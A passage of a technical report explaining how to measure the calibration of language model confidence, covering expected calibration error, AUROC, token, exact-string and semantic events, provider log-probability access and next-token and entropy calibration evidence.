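# What a language model's confidence predicts: token, exact-string and semantic calibration

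## Calibration and how a language model assigns probabilities

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days. If it rains on about seventy of them, the service is calibrated at 70%. If it rains on only forty, the service is overconfident, and if it rains on ninety, it is underconfident. Statisticians were writing about calibration in the early 1980s, and machine-learning researchers later applied the same standard to programs that assign probabilities to their own outputs.

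A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, generates text a piece at a time and computes a probability for every piece that could come next. A single answer comes with several probabilities, which can be far apart, so it matters which one is used as the model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an automated diagnosis system that should pass a patient to human doctors when its confidence is low. This works only if low confidence goes with a real chance of error.

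In this report, an event is an outcome being forecast, such as "the next word is X" or "this answer is correct". A confidence is any number from 0 to 1 attached to an event, wherever the number came from.

### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration like this:

P(the prediction is right | its confidence is p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right. The probability on the left is taken over a whole population of cases, so nobody can check the calibration of one answer, because a right or a wrong answer is compatible with 0.8. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the definition also depends on the distribution of questions, so good calibration on trivia does not guarantee good calibration on algebra.

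Almost no two cases share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort cases into bins (0.6 to 0.8, for example) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of cases that were right. A reliability diagram plots that fraction against the average confidence. The points all fall on the diagonal if calibration is perfect, and below it where the model is overconfident. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many cases are in each bin, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few predictions.

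"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared LeNet, a small image-recognition network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

To boil the diagram down to one number, people use the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy with each bin weighted by its size:

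ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of cases, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the fraction of those cases that were right and confₘ their average confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example in which a classifier labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad. The confidence is the probability of the label it picks. With five bins of equal width, the two lowest are empty.

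| Bin | Confidences when right | Confidences when wrong | Average confidence | Fraction right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.20 |

The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.20) / 9, or 0.104. A perfectly calibrated classifier would score 0. Nearly two thirds of the error comes from the top bin, where the classifier labelled a dog as a toad with confidence 0.92. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the top one, but these errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values. ECE also depends on the choice of bins (using ten raises it above 0.17), which is one of several ways it can mislead.

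### Discrimination

Pavlovic also describes a nearly useless classifier with a perfect ECE. Given ten pictures, seven of them of cats, it labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7. It is right seven times out of ten, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence is the same for every picture and so can't help anyone find the three mistakes.

It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

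The classifier is right on six of Pavlovic's nine pictures and wrong on three, which makes 18 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. No right prediction has higher confidence than the wrong one at 0.92, but five have higher confidence than the one at 0.63, and all six have higher confidence than the one at 0.51. The right prediction therefore has the higher confidence in 11 of the 18 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.61. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all nine would leave it at 0.61, even though the average confidence would drop to 0.36 for a classifier that is right two times in three.

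Calibration and the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones do not imply each other. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes this argument, and adds that earlier work on uncertainty about the meaning of an answer mostly reported ranking measures like AUROC and neglected calibration. A paper can therefore show that a confidence score ranks answers well without showing that answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

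In real data, too, calibration can improve without confidence becoming better at separating correct answers from mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, of which 296 were correct. The confidence taken directly from the model's probabilities averaged 0.973, against an accuracy of about 0.53. Dividing the model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities lowered the average to 0.531 and cut ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change well within the noise, so the rescaled confidence was no better at picking out mistakes. The remaining ECE means calibration was only partly fixed, even though average confidence almost exactly matched accuracy.

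*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compares confidence methods on multiple-choice questions about medical images. One score, Label NLL, was among the best at ranking on 11 of 12 models but among the worst calibrated on several of them.

Whether a model's confidence needs to be calibrated depends on the use. A hospital that wants to send a specialist the tenth of answers most likely to be wrong needs confidence scores that rank the answers well, even if the probabilities are distorted. If it wants to multiply the probability of a mistake by the harm the mistake would cause, it needs the probabilities to be accurate.

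### Tokens and strings

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give two reasons why models do not use only whole words. Some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, do not put spaces between words, so it is unclear where one word ends. The number of distinct words also keeps growing as a collection of text grows, so any fixed list of words would be incomplete. Pieces of words can be combined to form words that are not on the list.

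Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* illustrates this with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

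The probability of a whole string follows from the product rule. It is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on up to a special token that marks the end:

P(string | question) = P(t₁ | question) · P(t₂ | question, t₁) · … · P(end | question, t₁, …, tₖ)

The standard training loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the loss on a whole sequence is the sum of its next-token losses, as Nakkiran and colleagues write out. A model learning to predict single tokens is therefore also learning to assign probabilities to complete strings.

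### Choosing what to write

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so the same input always gives the same output. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats until it draws the end token.

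Software divides every score by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the leading token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. High temperatures flatten the distribution, and at 10 the four words in the example have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. The constant that reduced GPT-4.1's confidence was also a temperature, fitted at 16.5, which indicates how extreme the original probabilities were. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this one-number correction, known as temperature scaling, was surprisingly effective for ordinary classifiers.

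How developers train a model also shapes its probabilities. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow requests, often with a reward signal. A reasoning model has learned to work through a problem in a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer.

One model family can include all of these types. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used a single base model to produce an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes a thinking trace first. The term "base" is a little blurry, though, because the base model's training text deliberately included instruction examples and thinking traces. A model can therefore be trained on plenty of question-and-answer material and still only predict text.

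### The capital of Australia

Nakkiran and colleagues observe that a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The answer for Australia can also be worded in several ways, and that question has a tempting wrong answer too. Suppose a model sampling at temperature 1 answers the Australia question with the following invented probabilities.

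| Complete answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.32 |
| It's Canberra | 0.18 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 |
| Sydney | 0.25 |
| It's Sydney | 0.10 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every word is one token and that the model always stops after the name of the city. The probability of each first token is then the sum of the probabilities of the answers that begin with it. This gives 0.32 for "Canberra", 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28 for "It's", 0.25 for "Sydney" and 0.15 for "The". After "It's", the next token is "Canberra" with probability 0.18 / 0.28, or about 0.64. The product rule multiplies the token probabilities to recover the probability of the whole answer in the table, 0.28 × 0.64 ≈ 0.18.

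Greedy decoding starts with "Canberra" and stops there, which here is also the most likely complete answer, at 0.32. Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely answer, though. If 0.05 of probability moved from "Canberra" to "It's Sydney", "It's" would become the most likely first token, at 0.33. Greedy decoding would then write "It's Canberra", which has probability 0.18, even though "Canberra" alone would still have 0.27.

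Sampling produces a different kind of number, the share of answers that name a given city. Three of the five answers name the right city, Canberra, and their probabilities add up to 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.65. About 650 of a thousand samples would name Canberra, and 350 would name Sydney. This share also depends on the temperature. At 0.5 it rises to about 0.70, and near 0 every sample is "Canberra", even though the model has not changed.

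Even for one very short answer, at least two figures could be called the model's confidence. The most likely first token and the most likely string both have probability 0.32, but they match only because the model always stops after the city. All the ways of naming Canberra have a combined probability of 0.65. Someone who used 0.32 would conclude that the model is probably wrong, while someone who used 0.65 would conclude that it is probably right.

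## Choosing the event that confidence should predict

The two figures for the Canberra question, 0.32 and 0.65, are both correct, but they are probabilities of different events. So to measure calibration, we first have to choose which event the confidence should predict and how to check whether it happened.

### Five candidates

| Event | What settles it | Decision it serves | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
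| The next token is X | The token that comes next in a reference text | Suggesting the next word, or picking among options with one-token labels | Log-probabilities at one position |
| The answer is exactly this string | An exact match with a reference text | Accepting output where only one form will do, such as a product code | Log-probabilities for every token, or repeated sampling if answers are short |
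| The right answer belongs to this semantic class | A judgement that two answers mean the same | Accepting the model's usual answer to an open question, or passing the question to a person | Repeated sampling (text alone is enough) |
| This particular answer is correct | A check of that answer | Showing or acting on an answer that already exists, whoever wrote it | The log-probability of "True", repeated true-or-false verdicts, or a number the model writes |
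| The model will answer this question correctly | A check of the answer it goes on to give | Choosing between this model, a stronger one and a search before paying for an answer | A number the model writes, or a predictor trained on questions with known results |

Providers return a token's probability as its logarithm, called a log-probability. People often call the confidence for the fourth event P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a particular answer is correct. The confidence for the fifth is P(IK), where IK stands for "I know".

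A semantic class is a set of outputs with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues call the rule that assigns outputs to classes a collapsing function, written B, and define the probability of a class as the sum of the probabilities of its outputs. Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely class. In practice, people estimate it by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning. The class with the most samples is the plurality answer.

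The definition allows any B. If B puts every string in its own class, the semantic event is the same as the exact-string event. If B puts all strings in one class, the model has confidence 1 and is always right, so it is perfectly calibrated for a trivial event. Calibration depends on the choice of B, so a claim of semantic calibration means little unless the author specifies B.

Several of these events coincide on a multiple-choice question, where the option's letter is the whole answer, so a single next-token probability can serve for the string and the meaning too. The events differ more when the model writes a reasoning trace, because the same question can lead to many traces with different answers.

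### What current providers allow

Log-probabilities are hard to get from the newest commercial models. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a developer can request the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If the output token is not among the top 20, the API returns −9999.0. A program that adds this placeholder to the other log-probabilities will get a string probability of practically zero, even though the placeholder means only that the token was no more likely than the twentieth on the list. One request can return up to 128 samples, and OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them.

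Support for log probabilities differs between models, however. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a probability measured with reasoning off may not apply to the same model with reasoning on.

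Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through OpenAI's software library, mainly for testing. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability settings as ignored. Most unsupported settings cause no error, so code written for OpenAI's models will run but return no log-probabilities. Each request returns exactly one answer, so the 50 samples per question that Nakkiran and colleagues drew would take 50 requests. The English page lists any temperature from 0 to 1 as accepted, while the Chinese edition, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, also lists an error for anything below 1 on Claude 4.7 and newer models. This difference doesn't affect sampling at temperature 1, which Nakkiran and colleagues used.

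Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, but it apparently withholds them for newer models. In a later post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt reported that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. An unsigned reply describes this as intended behaviour for all 3.X models, which fits what the developer saw but is thin evidence of a company policy.

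People who run an open-weight model on their own machines have fewer restrictions. For example, nm-vllm, a program that runs such models, can return log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the output, according to its *Sampling Parameters* documentation. Users can therefore put a reference answer in the prompt and find out how likely the model was to write it, even if it never did.

For the strongest closed models, the practical events are those whose confidence can be measured from text output alone. Repeated sampling gives a semantic confidence, and asking the model for a verdict or a number gives a confidence for one answer or for the question as a whole. If the provider fixes the temperature, the sampled confidence describes the model at that setting.

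### Wording and meaning

Suppose that on each of 100 questions like the Canberra one, the model gives a total probability of 0.65 to three wordings of one answer and 0.35 to two wordings of another, split among the wordings as in the earlier table. The first answer is right on 65 of the questions and the second on the other 35. Semantic confidence is 0.65 on every question and the plurality answer is right on 65 of the 100, so the model is semantically calibrated on these questions.

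Testing the exact string requires a reference text for each question. Suppose the references for 100 questions vary in wording just as the model's answers do, so that 32 are the bare name of the first answer, 18 give the same name after "It's", and so on. The model's most likely string is the bare name, with probability 0.32. It matches the reference 32 times, so 0.32 is calibrated for reproducing the reference wording. But the bare name is correct whenever the first answer is, which is 65 times, so 0.32 is underconfident by 0.33 as a forecast of being correct.

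The result for exact strings also depends on how the references are worded. If every reference were a bare name, the most likely string would match 65 times, and 0.32 would be underconfident even for exact matching. The model and its semantic calibration would not change.

Semantic confidence predicts whether the plurality answer is right, but many applications sample only one answer, which may not be the plurality answer. On these questions, a single sample gives the first answer with probability 0.65 and the second with probability 0.35, and those answers are right 65% and 35% of the time. Overall, a single sample is right with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, so attaching 0.65 to every sampled answer is overconfident. Each sampled answer should carry the probability of its own class, 0.65 or 0.35.

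The chance of solving the question also depends on how the application uses the model's answers. It is 0.545 if the model gets one attempt and 0.65 if the application takes the most common answer from many samples. The chance that at least one of ten samples is right is 0.995, but that figure is useful only if something, such as a test suite for code, can identify a correct one.

Even after the event is defined by meaning, there are several ways to compute confidence from sampled answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification* compares seven scores computed from the same groups of answers. One counts the answers in each group, while others weight the answers by their probabilities. The paper introduces five of the seven, on the grounds that there is no agreed way to define a distribution over meanings.

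### Matching the reference and being right

Grouping answers by meaning removes differences of wording, but the reference answer can still be false. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a common answer is that you will get arthritis, which studies have not supported.

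If 70% of the web pages that answer this question blamed arthritis (an invented figure), a base model that had learned web text perfectly would give the arthritis answers a combined probability of 0.7. This probability is calibrated for predicting what a randomly chosen one of those pages says. It is not calibrated for predicting whether the answer is correct, because the arthritis answer is always wrong. More samples or better grouping of answers won't help, because 0.7 already describes the text accurately.

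An ordinary test set can hide the problem. Suppose a model has semantic confidence 0.7 on each of 1,000 questions. On 100 of them a misconception is the plurality answer, so the model is wrong every time, and on the other 900 it is right 700 times. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so a reliability diagram would show perfect calibration. Yet it is right on about 78% of the ordinary questions and none of the misconceptions, so a test on the misconceptions alone would show it to be severely overconfident.

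Nakkiran and colleagues score an answer as right when its class matches the class of the dataset's reference answer. This is the usual practice, but it measures correctness only as far as the references are correct. The difference between matching the reference and being correct is probably small for trivia with well-checked answers, but it could account for most of the result for medical advice collected from web forums.

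### From tokens to whole answers

A model can be calibrated on tokens without being calibrated on whole answers. Suppose every answer is ten tokens long and the model gives its top token probability 0.8 at every position. On half the questions, the top token always matches the reference. On the other half, it matches 60% of the time, independently at each position. The top token therefore matches 80% of the time overall, so the model's confidence in it is calibrated.

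The product rule gives the complete answer a probability of 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. On the easy half, however, the whole string always matches, and on the hard half it matches with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Overall, the exact string matches

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.006 ≈ 0.503

of the time, which is nearly five times the forecast.

The product rule is valid, but 0.8 is the right figure only on average over all positions, including those after a mismatch. Tests of next-token calibration usually include these positions because they feed the model the reference text up to each one. When the first token matches, the question is more likely to be easy, and the second token matches 85% of the time. After two matches the third token matches 89% of the time, and after nine matches the tenth matches 99.6% of the time. The product of these conditional frequencies, 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.89 × … × 0.996, is 0.503.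 A model that raised its confidence to match these frequencies would have correctly predicted how often the whole string matches.

The forecast can also be too high. If exactly two of the ten top tokens fail to match in every answer, at unpredictable positions, the tokens match 80% of the time and the complete string never does, but the forecast is still 0.107.

Evidence that a model is calibrated token by token does not show that it is calibrated on strings. Token probabilities multiply to the right string probability if each is right for the particular question and the text so far. Tests of next-token calibration check only that the probabilities are right on average over all questions, which is a much weaker condition.

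### From strings to classes

A model's probability for its top string can be calibrated even when its total probability for all strings with the same meaning is not. Suppose that, on many questions, a₁ and a₂ are two wordings of the same answer, b is a different answer, and the probability the model gives each string stays the same from question to question.

| Outcome | Model's probability | How often the reference is this |
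|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| a₁ or a₂ | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The top string is a₁, and its confidence of 0.4 is exactly right. The top class, which contains a₁ and a₂, has a confidence of 0.7 but is correct only half the time. Testing only the top string misses the 0.2 of probability that the model puts on a₂ but should put on b. Adjusting the model's confidence in a₁ would not fix this, because it is already correct.

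If the reference were a₂ half the time and b a tenth of the time, the class would be right 90% of the time, so its confidence of 0.7 would be underconfident. The top string would still be calibrated at 0.4.

### When grouping preserves calibration

The failure goes away if the model is calibrated for its whole distribution over strings. Write p for the complete list of probabilities that the model gives to strings on a question, and Y for the reference string. Full calibration means that

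P(Y = z | the list is p) = p(z), for every list p and every string z.

In words, among all the questions on which the model produces a particular list, each string is the reference exactly as often as the list implies. The model in the table fails this condition at a₂ and b.

Now let B be a fixed rule that assigns each string to a class, the same way on every question. The probability of class k is π(k), the sum of p(z) over all the strings z in that class. The claim is that the class probabilities are calibrated too:

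P(Y is in class k | the class probabilities are π) = π(k).

Among the questions on which the model produces a particular list p, each reference is a single string, so the chance that it falls in class k is the sum of the chances of the strings in k. By full calibration, each string z has chance p(z) of being the reference, so the sum over the class is π(k).

The other step deals with the fact that different lists can give the same class probabilities. For example, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) both give 0.7 to the class of a₁ and a₂. Within each group of questions that share a list, the reference falls in class k a fraction π(k) of the time. Pooling the groups averages numbers that are all equal to π(k), and the average is π(k) again. ∎

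Semantic confidence is then calibrated as well. Among questions with the same class distribution π, if the largest probability in π is 0.7, the most likely class is right 70% of the time. This holds for every such π, so the most likely class is also right 70% of the time across all questions whose largest class probability is 0.7.

The result also holds approximately, because grouping strings into classes can't increase the total absolute gap between probability and frequency. Gaps within a class either add up or partly cancel. In the table above, the total is 0.4 for the strings (0.2 each at a₂ and b) and 0.4 for the classes. But the gap for the top item alone grew from 0 to 0.2, so a calibrated top string doesn't guarantee a calibrated top class.

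The premise is hard to check, though, because two open-ended questions almost never get exactly the same list of string probabilities, so there are no groups in which to count how often each string occurs. The result is more useful for detecting miscalibration. If a model's classes are miscalibrated under a fixed rule, its distribution over strings must be miscalibrated too, even if the top string passes every test. But calibrated classes don't guarantee calibrated strings, as the Canberra questions with bare-name references showed.

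### Rules that depend on the question

The proof assumed that B assigns a string to the same class on every question. Nakkiran and colleagues let B depend on the question, which is useful because "Washington" can mean a person in one question and a city in another. But when B depends on the question, its classes can be miscalibrated even if the model is fully calibrated over strings.

Imagine a set of questions about a ferry timetable. Half ask when the morning boat leaves and half ask about the evening boat. The model gives the same probabilities for both halves.

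| String | Model's probability | Reference, morning questions | Reference, evening questions | Reference, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 am | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 7 pm | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Over all the questions, the last column matches the model's probabilities exactly, so the model has full calibration. A sensible grouping rule treats "7" as the same answer as "7 am" on morning questions and as "7 pm" on evening ones. In both cases the largest class gets probability 0.7 and always contains the reference, so the model's semantic confidence is 0.7 but its accuracy is 100%.

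The proof fails at its first step. Only half of the questions that share this list of probabilities have the class of "7" and "7 am", and in that half the references do not occur at the listed rates. The grouping rule depends on whether the time is in the morning or evening, which made no difference to the model's probabilities. The mismatch could also produce overconfidence. If whoever compiled the references had mixed up the two timetables, so that 60% of the morning references were "7 pm" and 60% of the evening ones were "7 am", the model would still be calibrated over strings, but its accuracy at the same confidence of 0.7 would be 40%.

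A stronger premise repairs the result. It is enough for the model to be calibrated separately on each set of questions that share a grouping rule:

P(Y = z | the list is p and the rule is B) = p(z).

Both steps of the proof then hold within each set, and the result still holds when the sets are pooled. A model whose probabilities were exactly right for each question would meet this condition for any rule. The ferry model does not, because its probabilities are right only on average across morning and evening.

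The simplest precaution when testing is to ask for answers in a form that means the same thing on every question, such as "7 am" instead of "7", so that one fixed rule works for all of them. This changes the prompt and may change the model's probabilities, so the result applies to the new prompt. If the rule has to depend on the question, the tester can measure calibration separately for each kind of question the rule treats differently. In the ferry example, this would give 0.7 against 1.0 on the morning questions and the same on the evening ones.

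## Measuring calibration of the next token

Of the five events, the next token is the easiest to check, because any text already contains the outcomes. The tester picks text that the model did not train on, such as articles from after its release, and works through it one position at a time:

1. Give the model the real text up to that position.
2. Record the most likely next token, with its probability as the confidence.
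3. Check whether that token is the one that comes next in the text.
4. Add the real token to the context, whether or not the model's token matched, and move on.

Suppose the text is "The ferry leaves at noon". After "The ferry leaves", the model gives "at" probability 0.6, so the tester records 0.6 and a match. After "The ferry leaves at", the top token is "the" with probability 0.2, so the tester records 0.2 and a miss. The tester then continues from the original text, "The ferry leaves at noon", rather than from "The ferry leaves at the", which is called teacher forcing. Sorting the records into bins gives a reliability diagram and an ECE. The test needs the top probability at every position of a given text, so in practice it needs an open-weight model.

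### Why log loss favours calibration

The training loss penalizes any gap between probability and frequency. Suppose that in a large group of contexts the model gives its top token probability q, and that token comes next a fraction a of the time. If we count all the other tokens as one outcome, the average loss on these contexts is

L(q) = −a · ln q − (1 − a) · ln(1 − q)

The derivative is zero only at q = a, where the loss is lowest. If a is 0.7, a model that gives 0.8 has a loss of 0.639, and lowering its confidence to 0.7 would cut the loss to 0.611. Nakkiran and colleagues call gaps like this "easy wins" and argue that training should not leave them in place. (Whether the argument extends from tokens to meanings is a harder question, which a later section takes up.)

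The argument covers only the text that the model trains on. A large network can overfit this text and become overconfident on new data, so the test should use text that was not in the training data.

A language model can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the example of a model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. They split a model's log loss into the randomness that no model could predict, the information in the context that the model misses, and the calibration error. The model that ignores context has no calibration error, but it misses a great deal of information.

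They also show that if a model is fully calibrated, its average log loss equals the average entropy of its next-token distributions on the same text. The entropy of a distribution is the average of −ln p over outcomes drawn from it, which is the average loss the model would have if the next tokens followed its probabilities.

### Evidence from base models

The newest evidence comes from the same paper, in which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities of 45 public checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi model families. Recalibration lowered log loss on held-out text by less than 0.34% for every checkpoint, so there was little miscalibration for their correction to remove.

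Research from before 2025 is mostly consistent with this, but it covers older models and some of it measured other events. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They drew 100,000 cases from the development and test portions of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and compared the model's top token with the real one at one random position in each sequence. With ten bins, ECE was below 0.1 at every size, and the largest model was only slightly better than the smallest. They also tested checkpoints from the training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. ECE dropped early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be calibrated long before it is good at predicting text.

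An ECE "below 0.1" is a fairly loose standard, since confidence can still be wrong by almost ten percentage points on average. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, measured ECEs between 0.029 and 0.098 on six translation models and called the models surprisingly miscalibrated, whereas Zhu and colleagues described models in much the same range as well calibrated. The words "well calibrated" in an abstract therefore mean little without the number, although the two measures differ somewhat because Kumar and Sarawagi counted every token in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability, and not just the top one.

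Kumar and Sarawagi also used teacher forcing, so the miscalibration they found did not come from models building on their own mistakes. Five of the six models were overconfident. In the top bin of the English–Vietnamese model, average confidence was 0.98 and accuracy was 0.82. The sixth model was slightly underconfident, probably because its training target gave the right token a probability of only 0.9. All six learned from pairs of translated sentences, so the results may not carry over to base models trained on large amounts of general text.

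Nakkiran and colleagues write that base models are typically calibrated on the next token, citing, among other works, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* by Desai and Durrett (2020). But Desai and Durrett tested BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models, after further training as classifiers for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. ECE was between 1.8% and 2.7% on data like the training data and between 3.6% and 12.6% on data from other sources. This is good evidence that calibration gets worse when the data changes, but they measured calibration on classification labels, not on the next token of running text.

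### Filler tokens

Many tokens in any text are easy to predict. After "in spite", the next word is almost always "of", and the first token of a long name usually determines the rest. Calibration averaged over all tokens can therefore look good even when the model is badly calibrated on the words that matter.

Suppose 90% of the tokens in a test are filler on which the model is perfectly calibrated. The other 10% are content words, such as names and dates, on which the model has confidence 0.9 but accuracy 0.7. The pooled ECE is

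0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.02

An ECE of 0.02 looks excellent, but the model is wrong on content words three times as often as its confidence implies. The ECE is 0.02 whether the content words have their own bin or share one with filler. If all the filler also had confidence 0.9 but was right 92.2% of the time, the two errors would cancel within the shared bin and the ECE would be about 0.

Kumar and Sarawagi found a real case of this in one of their English–German models. When the model's top prediction was the end-of-sentence token, with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time. The model's other tokens were much better calibrated. Each sentence has only one end token, so it has little effect on a pooled score, but an error there cuts a translation short or makes it run on.

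Measures based on log loss have the same weakness. Correcting the confidence on content words from 0.9 to 0.7 would reduce the loss by 0.154 on each. If they made up 4% of tokens and the average loss per token were 2 (an assumed figure), the total loss would fall by about 0.3%. Correcting a 20-point gap on one token in 25 could therefore reduce the total loss by less than the 0.34% that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report.

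The remedy is to score the important tokens separately. Zhu and colleagues did this with T-REx, a set of Wikipedia texts in which the names of people, places and other entities are labelled. They scored only the first token of each name, reasoning that a model that gets the first token right will probably get the rest. Model size made much more difference here than on general text, and larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. Evaluations of factual text should include this kind of result, and could also cover numbers, dates and the end token.

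Testing only the top token also misses errors in the probabilities of the other tokens, which can be miscalibrated even when the top token's is not. *Full-ECE* (2024) points out that these probabilities matter too, because sampling draws from the whole distribution.

### Which text counts as the outcome

A good score on web text shows that the model's probabilities match web text, but they may not match people's guesses about the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared Pythia's probabilities with the answers people gave when asked to complete a sentence. Pythia gave words that three out of four people chose an average probability of only about 0.25. This is compatible with the good results on the Pile, since people who are guessing probably converge on the obvious word, while writers often choose something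 else.

*Predict the Next Word* (2024) also compared models with groups of people, using a dataset with many human answers for each context. It advised against relying on ECE for models that generate text. When several continuations are natural, a low top probability can be correct, but ECE compares it with a single outcome.

Matching a corpus also doesn't make the model's statements true, as the arthritis question showed. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must invent facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Better data or a different architecture would not remove this lower bound.

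### Continuing its own text

All of these tests give the model real text as context. In use, the context also includes tokens the model has already sampled. If the model samples an odd word, the context no longer resembles the training data, and the probabilities that follow may be poor. They may make another odd word more likely, and so on, a process called error accumulation.

Teacher forcing can't detect it, because a text that the model has just made up has no reference token to compare with. Researchers compare two averages instead:

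- **Log loss:** the average of −ln p over the tokens of human text.
- **Entropy:** the average of −ln p over the tokens of text that the model itself generates.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generated text equals its log loss on human text. Generated text tends to be incoherent when entropy is higher than log loss and repetitive when it is lower.

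The idea goes back to *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The paper reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss and roughly the number of plausible next words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own generated text.

A model can fail this test and still be calibrated under teacher forcing. Teacher forcing evaluates the model's distributions only after human text, where log loss and entropy can match. Entropy calibration uses the distributions that follow the model's own text.

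Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the two averages can drift apart, but it is too loose to be reassuring. If a model's average error is ε per token over T tokens, with a vocabulary of M words, the gap per token is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) · (ln M + ln(1/ε) / T)

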